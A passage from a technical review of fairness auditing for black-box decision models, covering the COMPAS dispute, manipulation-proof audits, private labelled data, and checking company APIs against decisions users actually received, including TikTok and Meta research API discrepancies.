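Other results supported the same conclusion. Every mimic model of COMPAS, even a random forest, had a typical error of at least 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a shortage of records wasn't the main problem.

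The test detects a missing input only if the company's model uses it and it also helps predict the outcome. If a lender penalized a neighbourhood whose residents repay as well as anyone else, the outcome model would make no extra errors there, and the test could miss the penalty. This limitation is serious because such a penalty would be especially hard to justify. Mistakes in the records could also cause a false alarm, since a wrong entry for prior offences would cause both models to make errors about the same person.

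Zaccour and colleagues studied a different problem, faced by auditors who can query the model. Incomplete records can hide part of a large disparity.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In the COMPAS case, people disagreed mainly about what the disparities meant and where they came from. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) used a regression to adjust for age, sex and criminal history, and reported that the score was 45 percent more likely to predict a future crime of any kind for Black defendants than for White ones. It also found that the score's errors differed between the groups.

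Northpointe, which made COMPAS and now operates as equivant, disputed the analysis in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the scores are equally accurate for Black and White defendants. Equal accuracy is a different measure of fairness from the one ProPublica used. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also challenged the claim of bias.

Tan and colleagues' mimic model assigned higher risk to Black defendants and lower risk to White defendants than the outcome model did, which seemed to support ProPublica. It also assigned women higher risk than the outcomes warranted, and men lower. The researchers caution that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination.

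In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) rejected both analyses, mainly because most of the inputs were missing. According to COMPAS's documentation, the general score depends on age and 26 questionnaire items. The analysts had only four of those items, and none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on drug use. If the missing answers differ by age or race, a model without them will wrongly attribute their effects to age or race.

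They also thought ProPublica had handled age badly. Its regression grouped defendants into three broad age bands and ignored age differences within each band. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for White defendants. If the score falls with age inside a band, the regression can attribute part of the effect of age to race.

To estimate the effect of age separately, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no earlier arrests and the lowest possible risk on everything else, so they should differ only because of age. The documentation describes the effect of age as a straight line, but the lowest scores followed a curve. In a 2018 preprint of the paper, they estimated that the raw score falls by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

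The researchers subtracted this curve from each person's general score, then tried to predict the remainder with and without race as an input. The table shows the typical errors.

| Type of model | Error without race | Error with race |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 |

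Because race made so little difference to the errors, they suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion shares a weakness with judging a surrogate by its fidelity, since a small change in overall error can hide a noticeable difference between groups. Including race reduced the error in all four models by 2% to 3%. By a rough calculation for two groups of equal size, that reduction would be consistent with an average raw score difference of about 0.2 between Black and White defendants of the same age and record. For a young adult, being three or four years younger changes the score by about the same amount. The difference between Black and White defendants could come from the missing answers about work, education and drug use, so it doesn't show that COMPAS treats race itself as a risk.

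*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated", citing Rudin and colleagues, Flores and colleagues, and Northpointe's own report. But Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Northpointe can verify their reconstruction either. They also don't deny that the score's errors differ between groups. They show that a rule based only on age can produce similar differences, and question whether such differences are a good test of fairness.

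An auditor who could query COMPAS and get honest answers could settle the question about age by submitting the same record with different ages. To explain the difference between Black and White defendants, the auditor would also need complete questionnaires from a sample of both groups.

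## Private labelled data, when the company can change its answers

An auditor who sends a thousand test applicants to the lender learns the model's real gap only if the lender runs its real model on them. The lender may well recognize them as tests. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that auditors often connect through a research interface or from internet addresses that the company has agreed not to block, and that their queries follow recognizable patterns. Under current practice, regulators must also announce an audit in advance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compare this to Dieselgate, the scandal in which a car's computer recognized the test bench and reduced the engine's power to fake low emissions.

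Critics questioned a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm because the algorithm had behaved differently before the study. Such a difference makes the results unreliable whatever the company intended, but it doesn't prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

### Holding the company to its audited answers

Yan and Zhang proposed one defence in 2022, called manipulation-proof auditing. Godinot, in *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a doctoral thesis, describes it as a game with three stages:

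1. Before the audit, the company declares which family of models it uses, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. The auditor chooses some applicants and gets a decision on each.
3. After the audit, the company may switch to any other model in the family, as long as it makes the same decisions about the audited applicants.

The auditor tries to choose applicants so that every model the company could still switch to has nearly the same parity gap. This is easy if the models can differ in only a few ways. Suppose the lender can set only one income cutoff for each group. With 500 applicants in a group, the auditor could find the cutoff in nine queries by repeatedly halving the range, and would then know every decision in that group.

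The defence fails if the models are very flexible. Godinot, Tredan and Taïani (2024), in *Under manipulations, are there AI models harder to audit?*, studied how the difficulty of an audit depends on the type of model. For a family that can produce any set of decisions at all, Godinot gives a theorem titled "No need to aim":

range of possible gaps = 2 − (share of group A audited) − (share of group B audited)

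If the auditor checks 50 of the lender's 500 applicants in each group, the range is 2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.8. A gap can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the audit has ruled out only a tenth of the possibilities. It doesn't matter which 50 people the auditor picks from each group, because the auditor can't infer a completely flexible model's decision about one person from its decision about another.

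*Fairness Auditing* summarizes the 2024 result as proof that no strategy can do better than random sampling against such models. When the groups differ in size, the one useful choice the formula above leaves the auditor is to sample more from the smaller group. With 800 applicants in group A and 200 in group B, a random sample of 100 would again leave a range of about 1.8, but auditing 100 people from group B would reduce it to 1.5.

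Some models are more flexible than others. Godinot illustrates this with a model that is a list of people to approve, with room for a limited number of names. If the lender's list could hold 100 names and the audit of 100 applicants had found 10 of them, the lender could assign the remaining 90 all to group A or all to group B, so the range would be 90/500 + 90/500 = 0.36.

Real models fall between these cases, but a company can choose one that is hard to audit. Godinot compared linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets. Choosing the settings that left the most room for manipulation lowered accuracy by less than 1%, except for trees and linear models on data about students' grades.

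### How far the gap can grow after certification

*Fairness Auditing* also calculates how biased a completely flexible company can make its model after passing an audit. Suppose the lender shows the auditor a model that approves 260 members of group A and 240 of group B, as its surrogate does. The gap is 0.04, and the auditor certifies the model after checking 100 applicants. The lender then replaces it with one that is as biased as possible without contradicting those 100 decisions.

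To widen the gap, the lender can approve the 240 members of A whom the certified model rejects, and reject the 240 members of B whom it approves. That gives N = 480 decisions worth changing. If the auditor has checked B of them, the gap can still rise by at least

(N − B) ÷ s_max

where s_max is the size of the larger group. (If B is larger than N, the minimum is zero.) For the lender, this is (480 − 100) ÷ 500 = 0.76, which would take the gap from 0.04 to 0.80. With two groups of equal size, the bound is exact. The auditor would have to check all 480 people to rule out any increase.

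Even the figure of 0.76 is optimistic for the auditor, because it assumes that all 100 checks went to people whose decisions were worth changing. A random sample of 100 would include only about 48 such people and leave room for a rise of about 0.86. An auditor who checked only rejected members of A and approved members of B would also see approval rates of 0% and 100%, and could not use them to estimate the certified model's gap.

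The paper therefore considers a second kind of auditor, who must also estimate the certified gap to within a tolerance α (alpha). If the auditor checks equal numbers from two groups of equal size s, the possible rise is

(N − (B ÷ 2) × (1 + t)) ÷ s

where t is the certified gap plus α. With a tolerance of 0.05, t is 0.09 and the lender's gap can rise by 0.85, about the same as with a random sample.

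These figures assume that the company can reverse the decision on any one applicant without affecting anyone else. The researchers also tested logistic regression and neural networks on data about students, German borrowers and the Florida defendants. The gap always rose by less than the bound. For logistic regression on the Florida data, the rise was very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. Checking borderline cases worked better than checking random ones, especially for neural networks.

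The approach also assumes that the company has to stand by the decisions it gives the auditor. Without a safeguard, a lender that recognizes the auditor's queries can indefinitely use one model for the auditor and another for everybody else. Cryptography could help to prevent this if the company committed to its model before the audit. *AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fairness proof for a model of 100 small trees takes 42 seconds to produce.

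### Which answers an auditor would believe

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues start from this harder case of audit manipulation. They also assume that the company sees all the auditor's questions before answering any. They intend this as a worst case, since in practice auditors often ask one question at a time, which makes manipulation more difficult.

Their auditor knows something about the task before asking anything. This knowledge defines a set of models that the auditor would find plausible. An auditor who knows that the lender uses small decision trees, for example, would find only small decision trees plausible. One who has collected some genuine past decisions would find plausible only the models that agree with them. The auditor then asks two questions about the answers:

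- Are they fair, meaning that their parity gap is zero or close to it?
- Could they have come from a plausible model?

If the answers are fair but implausible, the auditor concludes that the company changed them.

The researchers make two assumptions, which they call axioms. The first is that the company's real model is in the plausible set, so the auditor never accuses an honest company of lying. The second is that at least one plausible model is fair. Otherwise the auditor would know without an audit that the company's model was unfair.

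### Why the auditor's data must be secret

From these assumptions, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the auditor's knowledge offers no protection if the company also has it. By the second axiom, at least one model is both fair and plausible. A company that knows which models the auditor finds plausible can look for such a model and send the auditor that model's answers. Those answers pass both checks, however biased the company's real model is.

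The theorem applies to any kind of knowledge, including public reference data. If an auditor tested the lender on a well-known credit dataset, the lender could look up who had repaid and prepare answers that were accurate and fair on exactly the people in that dataset.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues say FRAUD-Detect has this weakness because its evidence comes from the company's own model, so the company knows all of it. They equate the weakness with what Shamsabadi and colleagues call irreducibility, but the informed adversary is a better example of the weakness.

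### Comparing the answers with known outcomes

The theorem leaves the auditor one way forward, which is to use knowledge that the company lacks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose a private labelled dataset, with each person's group and the correct decision about them. A model is plausible if its error rate on these people is below a threshold τ (tau). Godinot, one of the researchers, writes out the full test with a separate limit ε (epsilon) for the gap:

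1. Send everyone in the dataset to the company and record its decisions.
2. Calculate the share of decisions that differ from the correct ones.
3. Calculate the parity gap in the decisions.
4. Pass the company if the error rate is below τ and the gap is below ε.

As written, step 4 compares ε with the signed gap, so a model that strongly favoured the other group would pass. An auditor should use the absolute value of the gap instead.

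Suppose the auditor has 500 labelled applicants from each group, and the lender's real model approves 300 of A and 200 of B. It makes 150 wrong decisions, an error rate of 15%. The auditor sets τ at 18% and ε at 0.05. The lender's honest answers would fail because the gap in approval rates is 0.20. To report a gap of 0.04, the lender has to change at least 80 answers, for example by rejecting 40 people in A whom the model approves and approving 40 in B whom it rejects.

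Each change creates an error if the model was right about that person and corrects one if the model was wrong. If the model is right about a share a of the changed cases, the number of errors rises by 80 × (2a − 1). Whether the lender gets caught depends on which 80 people it chooses:

| Cases the lender changes | Share on which its model was right | Reported error rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
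| Random approvals in A and rejections in B | 85% | 20.6% | Fail |
| Borderline cases | 55% | 15.8% | Pass |
| Only its model's mistakes | 0% | 7.0% | Pass |

The last row is possible only if the lender knows the correct answers. It shows how useless public data would be, because the false answers would be both fairer and more accurate than the honest ones.

The second row is the bigger problem for an auditor whose data really are secret. Many loan applications are close calls, on which even a good model does little better than guessing, so changing those decisions adds almost no errors. The same trick would be riskier for the company on an easier task. If the model made only 2% errors overall and were right about 80% of the borderline cases, changing 80 of them would raise the error rate from 2% to 6.8%.

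### The nearest fair answers

A company that can't see the auditor's labels has to guess which answers will look plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues argue that its best guess is its own model's answers, because it trained the model to give good answers on similar data. The company should therefore change only as many of those answers as it must to make the full set fair.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that, as with misleading surrogates, a company can use any method of repairing an unfair model to deceive the auditor. The company applies the repair only when answering the auditor's questions.

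It also matters which answers the company changes. In the lender's table, all three strategies change 80 answers, so they are equally close to the real model by this measure, but one fails and two pass. A company should therefore also prefer to change the decisions it is least sure about, which it can identify from its model's scores.

### The detection rate, with a sign corrected

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give a formula for how often the test would catch a company that reports the nearest fair answers. They treat each set of answers to n questions as a point in n-dimensional space. Plausible sets form a ball centred on the correct answers, and the ball's radius is the threshold τ, which is a distance here instead of a percentage. The fair sets form a flat surface that passes through the ball at a distance δ (delta) from its centre. The auditor doesn't know where in the ball the company's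 real model lies, so the researchers assume that every position is equally likely.

The company moves its answers from the real model to the flat surface by the shortest route, which is at right angles to the surface. The auditor misses the change if the new point is still inside the ball. This happens if the real model lies directly above or below the disc where the surface cuts through the ball. All such positions together make up a cylinder, as long as the distance from the surface to its mirror image on the other side of the centre, and a rounded cap at each end. So

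detection rate = 1 − (caps' share of the ball) − (cylinder's share of the ball)

With two questions, the ball is a flat disc and the cylinder is a rectangle. If δ is half of τ, the caps take up 39% of the disc and the rectangle 55%, leaving a detection rate of about 6%.

The formula printed in the preprint gives 116% for the same case, which is impossible for a probability. The proof correctly subtracts both shares until its last step, where it loses a minus sign and adds the cylinder back. In full, the corrected formula is

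1 − (1 ÷ W_n) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (δ/τ) × (1 − δ²/τ²)^((n−1)/2)]

where the integral runs from 0 to arccos(δ/τ), and W_n is the same integral from 0 to π/2. The preprint has a minus sign in place of the plus, and Godinot repeats it in the thesis.

The mistake also undermines a result that the researchers derive from the formula, a minimum detection rate equal to the cylinder's share of the ball. The table compares the figures, which are approximate for 1,000 questions.

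| Questions | δ/τ | Rate as printed | Corrected rate | Claimed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.06 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.14 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

In the first two rows, the corrected rate is far below the supposed minimum. The paper's two extreme cases still hold after the correction. If the correct answers are themselves perfectly fair (δ = 0), the auditor never catches the company. If δ equals τ, the auditor always catches it, but only because no plausible model is fair, which breaks the second axiom and means that an honest company with a fair model would fail too.

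Based on the claimed minimum, Godinot advises auditors with large datasets to choose data whose correct answers are close to, but not exactly at, parity. Under the corrected formula, the detection rate rises steadily with δ, which supports the opposite advice. Intuitively, the more the correct answers favour group A, the more of them a company has to get wrong to report equal approval rates.

The corrected formula overstates how well large audits catch manipulation, because it assumes that every position in the ball is equally likely. Suppose the correct answers have a gap of 0.10 and the auditor tolerates 20% errors. Then δ/τ is roughly 0.11, and the formula gives a detection rate of 99% with 1,000 questions. But in a space with 1,000 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies very close to its surface, so the assumption places nearly every honest model right at the limit of what the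 auditor tolerates, where almost any manipulation would push it over. A real company's model may be much more accurate than the limit requires, which leaves room to change some answers.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an auditor can always calculate in advance the chance of catching a manipulator. Even with the sign corrected, that number depends too heavily on where honest models are assumed to fall for an auditor to rely on it, and the researchers' own experiments are a better guide.

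### How much unfairness companies could hide

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits on two public datasets. The first, ACSEmployment, comes from the US census. They trained logistic regressions and boosted decision trees on it to predict whether people in Minnesota aged 16 to 90 had a job in 2018. The groups were people recorded as White alone and everyone else. The second, CelebA, contains photographs of celebrities. They trained a small neural network on it to predict attributes such as smiling or high cheekbones, and the groups were men and women.

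To produce the company's false answers, researchers adapted four existing methods of repairing unfair models. They measured the unfairness each method could conceal as the difference between the parity gap in the model's real answers and the gap in the false ones.

They found that before any threshold was applied, companies could conceal 10 to 20 percentage points of the model's gap on every task. Nearly all the methods could hide the gap completely. The honest models' error rates ranged from about 10% to about 20%, depending on the data and model type, so no single threshold would suit every audit.

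They then added a threshold for each task, equal to the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained for it. For audits of 100 to 5,000 people, they looked for the most unfairness a company could conceal while keeping its error rate below the threshold.

| Task | Model | Concealable unfairness as the audit grew |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling (CelebA) | Neural network | Fell to zero |
| High cheekbones (CelebA) | Neural network | Stayed above zero |
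| Employment (ACSEmployment) | Boosted decision trees | Stayed above zero |
| Employment (ACSEmployment) | Logistic regression | Stayed above zero |

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues attribute the exception to how easy it is to tell whether someone is smiling. Good models make few errors on that task and differ little in accuracy, so the auditor can set a strict threshold. On the other tasks, they write, "the platform can hide in the noise", meaning that its changed answers can pass for ordinary errors.

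More data can't solve this problem, because a larger sample only makes the measured error rate more precise. With an error rate of 18%, the margin of error is about 7.5 percentage points when the auditor tests 100 people and 1.1 points for 5,000. The lender that changed only borderline cases raised its error rate by 0.8 points and stayed below the threshold, and testing more people would not have changed that.

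Two of the four methods hid the most bias. One trains models under an approximate fairness constraint. The other changes decisions close to the model's cutoff, and its success fits the lender's example.

Predicting who will repay a loan is probably more like predicting who has a job than like recognizing a smile. On this evidence, a private labelled dataset would reduce how much a dishonest lender could hide, but rarely to zero.

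### When the labels are wrong

The test treats the auditor's labels as correct. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues give the example of a social media post that clearly should pass a moderation filter, so a company can't justify blocking it. Lending has fewer such clear cases, and the correct decision about people who never got a loan is partly guesswork.

Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the honest lender's error rate would appear to be 18.5% instead of 15%, and the auditor would have to raise its 18% threshold to avoid accusing an honest company. The error rate of the careless lender that changed 80 random decisions would appear to be 23.5%. The gap between the two lenders would shrink only from 5.6 percentage points to 5.0.

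Biased labels are a more serious problem. Suppose the labels record loan officers' decisions, and the officers rejected 50 creditworthy members of group B. A lender whose model approved these applicants would appear to make 50 extra errors, raising its measured error rate by five percentage points, while a lender whose model copied the officers' decisions would look accurate. The auditor could then accuse the fairer lender of falsifying its answers.

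An auditor who uses only cases where the right decision is beyond doubt, such as applicants with large savings and no debts, may miss a dishonest lender's changes. The lender can close the gap by changing its answers only for borderline applicants, for whom the labels are less reliable.

### How long the data can stay private

The auditor has to send the company people's details to get decisions on them, so the company always learns who is in the dataset. Only the correct answers can remain secret, and a lender that buys records from a credit bureau might be able to look those up. It might also know some of them already from having lent to the same people.

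Reusing the dataset makes it harder to keep secret. If the auditor reports an exact error rate after each audit, the lender can change one answer before the next audit and see whether the rate goes up or down, which reveals the correct answer for that person. It could also change 20 answers at once and work out how many had been right. After enough audits, the dataset would be effectively public, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' theorem would apply in full.

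Auditors can slow this down by announcing only whether a company passed and by collecting new data for each audit. But labelled data are expensive to collect, and a company that can't see the labels can't point out mistakes in them. A court would probably want the evidence disclosed before it punished a company for lying. The auditor could then disclose the labels and never use them again.

The labels are also never fully secret, because a company with an accurate model can predict most of them. It can't tell which of its predictions are wrong, so it can't do as well as the lender in the table's last row. But it usually knows which predictions are uncertain, and that was enough for the lender that changed only borderline cases.

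### Honest companies with inaccurate models

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues state that their test has no false positives, but this follows from their first axiom, which assumes that every honest company's model is accurate enough. An honest lender whose model has a 22% error rate would fail the 18% threshold, just like a dishonest lender with a better model.

The threshold in the experiments makes this likely. It equals the error rate of the best model the researchers trained, so any honest model that is less accurate would be treated as dishonest. The experiments measure how much a dishonest company could hide at that threshold, but not how many honest companies would fail. The researchers leave for future work the option of setting the threshold using a range of trained models. That would loosen the threshold, so fewer honest companies would be wrongly accused, but dishonest ones could hide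 more.

Companies that have made a real effort to be fair are at particular risk of being mistaken for companies that change their answers for the audit. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and the correct decision is to approve 60% of A and 40% of B. A lender that approves equal shares of both groups must get at least 10% of its decisions wrong, before counting any ordinary mistakes. If it used a repair method on its model and applied the result to everyone, its answers to the auditor would be identical to those of a lender that used the method only during the audit, so no threshold could separate the two.

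A failed test therefore shows only that the answers are less accurate than the auditor expected. To find out why, the auditor could compare their accuracy with the accuracy the company reported before the audit. Suppose the lender had filed a dated test report with an error rate of 15%, but 20.6% of its answers to the auditor were wrong. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so chance probably wouldn't explain the difference. The auditor's applicants might be harder to judge than the lender's, but the lender would have to show this.

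The same comparison wouldn't expose the lender that changed only borderline cases, since its 15.8% error rate fits the filed report. To catch that lender, the auditor would need some of the decisions that real applicants received.

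## Comparing audit answers with decisions users received

A private labelled dataset contains the correct decision about each person, while a rejection letter shows what the lender decided. If a lender wrongly rejected a creditworthy applicant but tells the auditor it approved her, its answer will match her label and make the lender look more accurate. The answer will still contradict her rejection letter.

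Auditors can therefore use real decisions to resolve two cases that they couldn't resolve with labels. The lender that changed 80 borderline answers passed the accuracy test with an error rate of only 15.8%, but those 80 answers would differ from the decisions the same people received. Auditors also couldn't use labels to distinguish a lender that had made its model fairer for everyone from one that had done so only during the audit, but only the second lender's answers would contradict its letters. An honest lender with an inaccurate model would pass this comparison, because its answers and letters contain the same mistakes.

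A trusted stream is a record of real decisions that the company hasn't adjusted for the audit. It might consist of letters that applicants received, or results that the public website shows to people the company takes for ordinary customers.

### Counting the mismatches

In *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (2023), Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues proposed that auditors compare data from two sources. The company provides an API, an interface through which programs request data, for audits, and the auditor covertly collects decisions from the public website. The March 2026 revision, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, turns the comparison into a statistical test.

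The two sources often contain different information. A hiring company's API might give each candidate's gender and the decision, while its website shows only CVs. The auditor then needs a mapping, which is a rule for working out from the website's data what the API should return. Here, the mapping could guess gender from first names. Some guesses will be wrong, so even an honest company will produce some mismatches.

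Suppose the auditor compares 127 people and the mapping is right 94.2% of the time. An honest company would then produce about 7.4 mismatches on average (5.8% of 127). The number of mismatches follows a binomial distribution, so an honest company would have 12 or more 6.6% of the time and 13 or more 3.3% of the time. An auditor who wants to accuse fewer than 5% of honest companies should therefore flag only companies with 13 or more mismatches.

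If the company changes a share f of all the answers that the auditor checks, the researchers' formula becomes

expected mismatch rate = f × accuracy + (1 − f) × (1 − accuracy)

The comparison reveals a changed answer when the mapping is correct, but a mapping error makes an unchanged answer look wrong. The table shows both effects for the lender's 1,000 applicants, using the same 127 comparisons and approximate detection rates.

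| Answers the lender changes | What the auditor measures | Expected mismatches | Chance of 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ratio of 0.67, gap of 0.20 | 7.4 | 3% |
| 40 rejections in group B | Ratio of 0.80 | 11.9 | 40% |
| 40 approvals in A and 40 rejections in B | Gap of 0.04 | 16.3 | 85% |

The second lender is hard to catch because it was already close to the 0.8 threshold and had little to change. With 500 comparisons, the auditor would catch it about 90% of the time.

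If the auditor can tell that two records describe the same person, it can compare just the decisions. A wrong guess about gender then doesn't matter, and the auditor needs far fewer comparisons.

### Why the company must not supply the accuracy rate

The threshold of 13 depends on the mapping's accuracy, so a company that supplies the accuracy figure can avoid being flagged by understating it. Suppose the lender that changed 80 answers claims the mapping is wrong 15% of the time. The auditor would expect 19 mismatches and flag only 27 or more. The lender produces about 16, so it would almost always pass. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the lender's mismatch rate of 12.9% would still be below 15%.

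Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always find a false accuracy rate that hides its changes. They recommend that auditors build the mapping from outside sources, such as a national census.

They also claim in their conclusion that no amount of extra data can make up for a mapping below a minimum accuracy. That is true only for a fixed number of comparisons. By the formula above, changed answers raise the mismatch rate whenever the mapping is better than a coin toss, so enough comparisons would reveal them. In practice, the auditor is limited by how precisely they know the mapping's accuracy. Changing 40 answers raises the lender's mismatch rate from 5.8% to 9.3%. An auditor who knew only that the mapping fails between 5% and 10% of the time couldn't tell whether any answers had been changed.

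### The test on Adult Income

The researchers tried the method on the Adult Income dataset. Their model had a disparate impact ratio of 0.24 between women and men, and the simulated company hid this disparity by changing some of the women's unfavourable predictions to favourable ones.

The share it has to change follows from the definition of the ratio. Write μ for the real ratio, τ for the ratio the company wants to show, and Y for the share of men with favourable predictions. The share of women with favourable predictions is μY. If the company changes a share γ (gamma) of the women's other predictions, their favourable rate rises by γ × (1 − μY), and dividing by Y gives an apparent ratio of μ + γ × (1/Y − μ). To reach τ, the company therefore needs

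γ = (τ − μ) ÷ (1/Y − μ)

For the lender, this is (0.80 − 0.67) ÷ (1.67 − 0.67) = 0.13, or 40 of the 300 rejections in group B. The paper's formula divides the auditor's margin of error by τ − 1/Y. Since 1/Y is at least 1 and τ is 0.8, the result is negative, which is impossible for a share of answers.

On Adult Income, the company had to change 32% of the women's unfavourable predictions. By the corrected formula, this implies the model predicted high incomes for about half of the men and 12% of the women. The auditor guessed gender from first names with 94.2% accuracy. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons.

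That 70% detection rate is hard to reproduce. The 32% applies only to women with unfavourable predictions. Using it in the mismatch formula as the share of all answers changed would give about 43 mismatches and make detection almost certain. If women were a third of the cases, the company would have changed about 9% of all answers, and the auditor would detect this about 92% of the time. A 70% rate would fit if only about 6% of all answers had changed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so auditors should calculate the detection rate for their own case instead of relying on the 70%.

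The researchers also tried other ways of changing the women's results to reach ratios just above 0.8. Detection fell to 57% when the company raised women's scores, and to 37% when it changed only the predictions of women who were already close to the cutoff. These differences are surprising because the ratio depends on how many women get favourable predictions, not on which women get them. Every method that reaches about the same ratio must therefore change about as many answers, and a test that counts mismatches should catch them all about equally often. Such consistent detection would be an advantage over private labelled data, where a company can hide its changes among borderline cases.

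The mapping's accuracy also depends on how the experiment was set up. Adult Income contains no names, so the researchers gave everyone a random name from the ten most popular for girls and the ten most popular for boys in France in 2024. Their rule treats names ending in a, e or i as female, decides names ending in h or y by coin toss, and treats the rest as male. It gets 18 of the 20 names right and guesses on Romy and Noah, so its expected accuracy is 95%. Among real French adults, the rule would misclassify every Pierre and Philippe as female. If the mapping were wrong 10% of the time and the auditor still assumed 5.8%, an honest company would reach 13 mismatches about half the time.

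### When the auditor can do without the API

Each query the auditor uses to check answers leaves one fewer for measuring the ratio. With the split that the researchers highlight, the auditor made about 340 comparisons and always caught the company, but the margin of error for the ratio was 0.57, too wide to distinguish 0.24 from 0.8.

The auditor could also use the trusted decisions to measure the ratio. In 2023, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved more generally that an auditor who can check every API answer against a trusted source can collect enough trusted data to reach the same conclusion without the API. So an auditor who needs the API has to accept at least some of its answers without checking them.

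The researchers illustrated this with an invented video platform that paid a third of its 1,000 creators ten times as much per view as the rest. The API gave each creator's popularity and earnings. The website showed each video's views and pay rate, so the auditor could calculate each creator's earnings by adding up their videos. In both sources, the more popular of two creators earned more in 77.6% of comparisons, below the 80% the researchers required.

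An API is still useful because collecting data from a website is slow. The auditor's programs have to imitate human users to avoid being blocked, and the website may not show the data the audit needs. It therefore makes sense to use the API for most of the audit and check a random sample of its answers against the website.

### Discrepancies at TikTok and Meta

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues expect an API that only duplicates a public website to match it exactly, and they write that any discrepancy would signal intentional manipulation. Researchers who compared real platforms' APIs with what users saw found many discrepancies that could have other causes.

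*Researcher Data Access Under the DSA* (Darius, 2024) describes collecting posts by about 400 European political parties around the 2024 European elections. TikTok's research API reported far fewer views and shares than its app and website did. The team noticed that some figures looked wrong, then compared the two sources systematically using a scraper, a program that copies data from web pages. They told TikTok, and by July 2024 only small differences remained. Darius suggests that the API was using an outdated or incorrect database.

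Whole records can also be missing. Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's Research API*, started with about 260,000 videos from viewing histories that users had donated. At first, TikTok's API returned nothing for 70,239 of them. About 36% of those were deleted, private or visible only to friends. The researchers recovered others by requesting them again, because one unavailable video in a batch of 100 could prevent the API from returning some of the other videos. About one in eight of the donated videos were public but still missing from the API. Some came from Canada, which TikTok's documentation excludes, and many were advertisements. The researchers couldn't explain the remaining gaps, and they state that they aren't accusing TikTok of anything.

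*Auditing Meta and TikTok Research API Data Access under Article 40(12)* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) used test accounts to record the posts that TikTok and Instagram recommended during two election campaigns. The research APIs could supply only about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. One of Meta's published rules could explain almost all of the missing Instagram posts, because it gave full access only to data from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the recommended posts came from smaller accounts. There is some doubt about this explanation, because Meta had lowered the limit to 1,000 followers about two months before the Instagram collection began.

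In 2021, Facebook admitted a much larger error in data it had given to researchers. It had accidentally left out people with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users, as Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) explain in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*. According to Engadget, the researcher Fabio Giglietto discovered this by comparing the data with a report that Facebook had published. Both sources came from Facebook, so the comparison revealed the error only because they were inconsistent. The error made Facebook look worse, since fake news received 10% of clicks in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected version.

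A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask the company for an explanation. The direction of the mismatches can help an auditor decide whether to believe that explanation. If the lender's API rejects members of A who have approval letters and approves members of B who have rejection letters, the errors make the lender look fairer. Careless record-keeping would probably produce errors in both directions. The company's intentions may matter less if the law requires accurate data. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the European Commission has preliminarily found that both TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers the access that EU law requires.

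### Collecting decisions from users

People can donate their letters or download their account data for the auditor. The auditor then gets real decisions without imitating customers, but the donors are self-selected. If mostly rejected applicants donate, their letters can still show that the lender's answers are false. The letters are less suitable for measuring the gap, because they distort approval rates as a group of complainants would.

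Donated records also become harder to match over time. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) collected the histories of 347 users, who had viewed about 4.9 million different videos. It found details for only 83.4% of the videos because the rest had since been deleted or made private.

The missing records may differ from the others. When Bekavac and Mayer looked again for the TikTok posts their test account had been shown, around a fifth were unavailable, and between 32.5% and 42% of the missing posts had been played more than 100,000 times. Facebook's data had a similar problem even after the correction, because it covered only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times. Allen and colleagues estimate that fake news accounted for 7% of clicks on those links but only 2.5% of all clicks on links from Facebook.

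A change in the model can also produce mismatches. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) criticized the Facebook study mentioned earlier for not accounting for temporary emergency changes to the news feed after the 2020 US election. Suppose the lender updates its model in May and the new version changes 5% of decisions. An auditor who compares June's API answers with April's letters would expect 13 mismatches among 127 people, so an honest lender would fail about half the time. The auditor should therefore note the date of every letter and ask the lender to run the version it was using on that date.

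### Testing the surrogate on real decisions

The auditor can also run the lender's surrogate on everyone who has a letter. This shows whether the explanation fits the decisions people received, even if the lender's API answers are false. The table gives the expected share of disagreements for the surrogate, assuming the auditor matches every letter to the right person.

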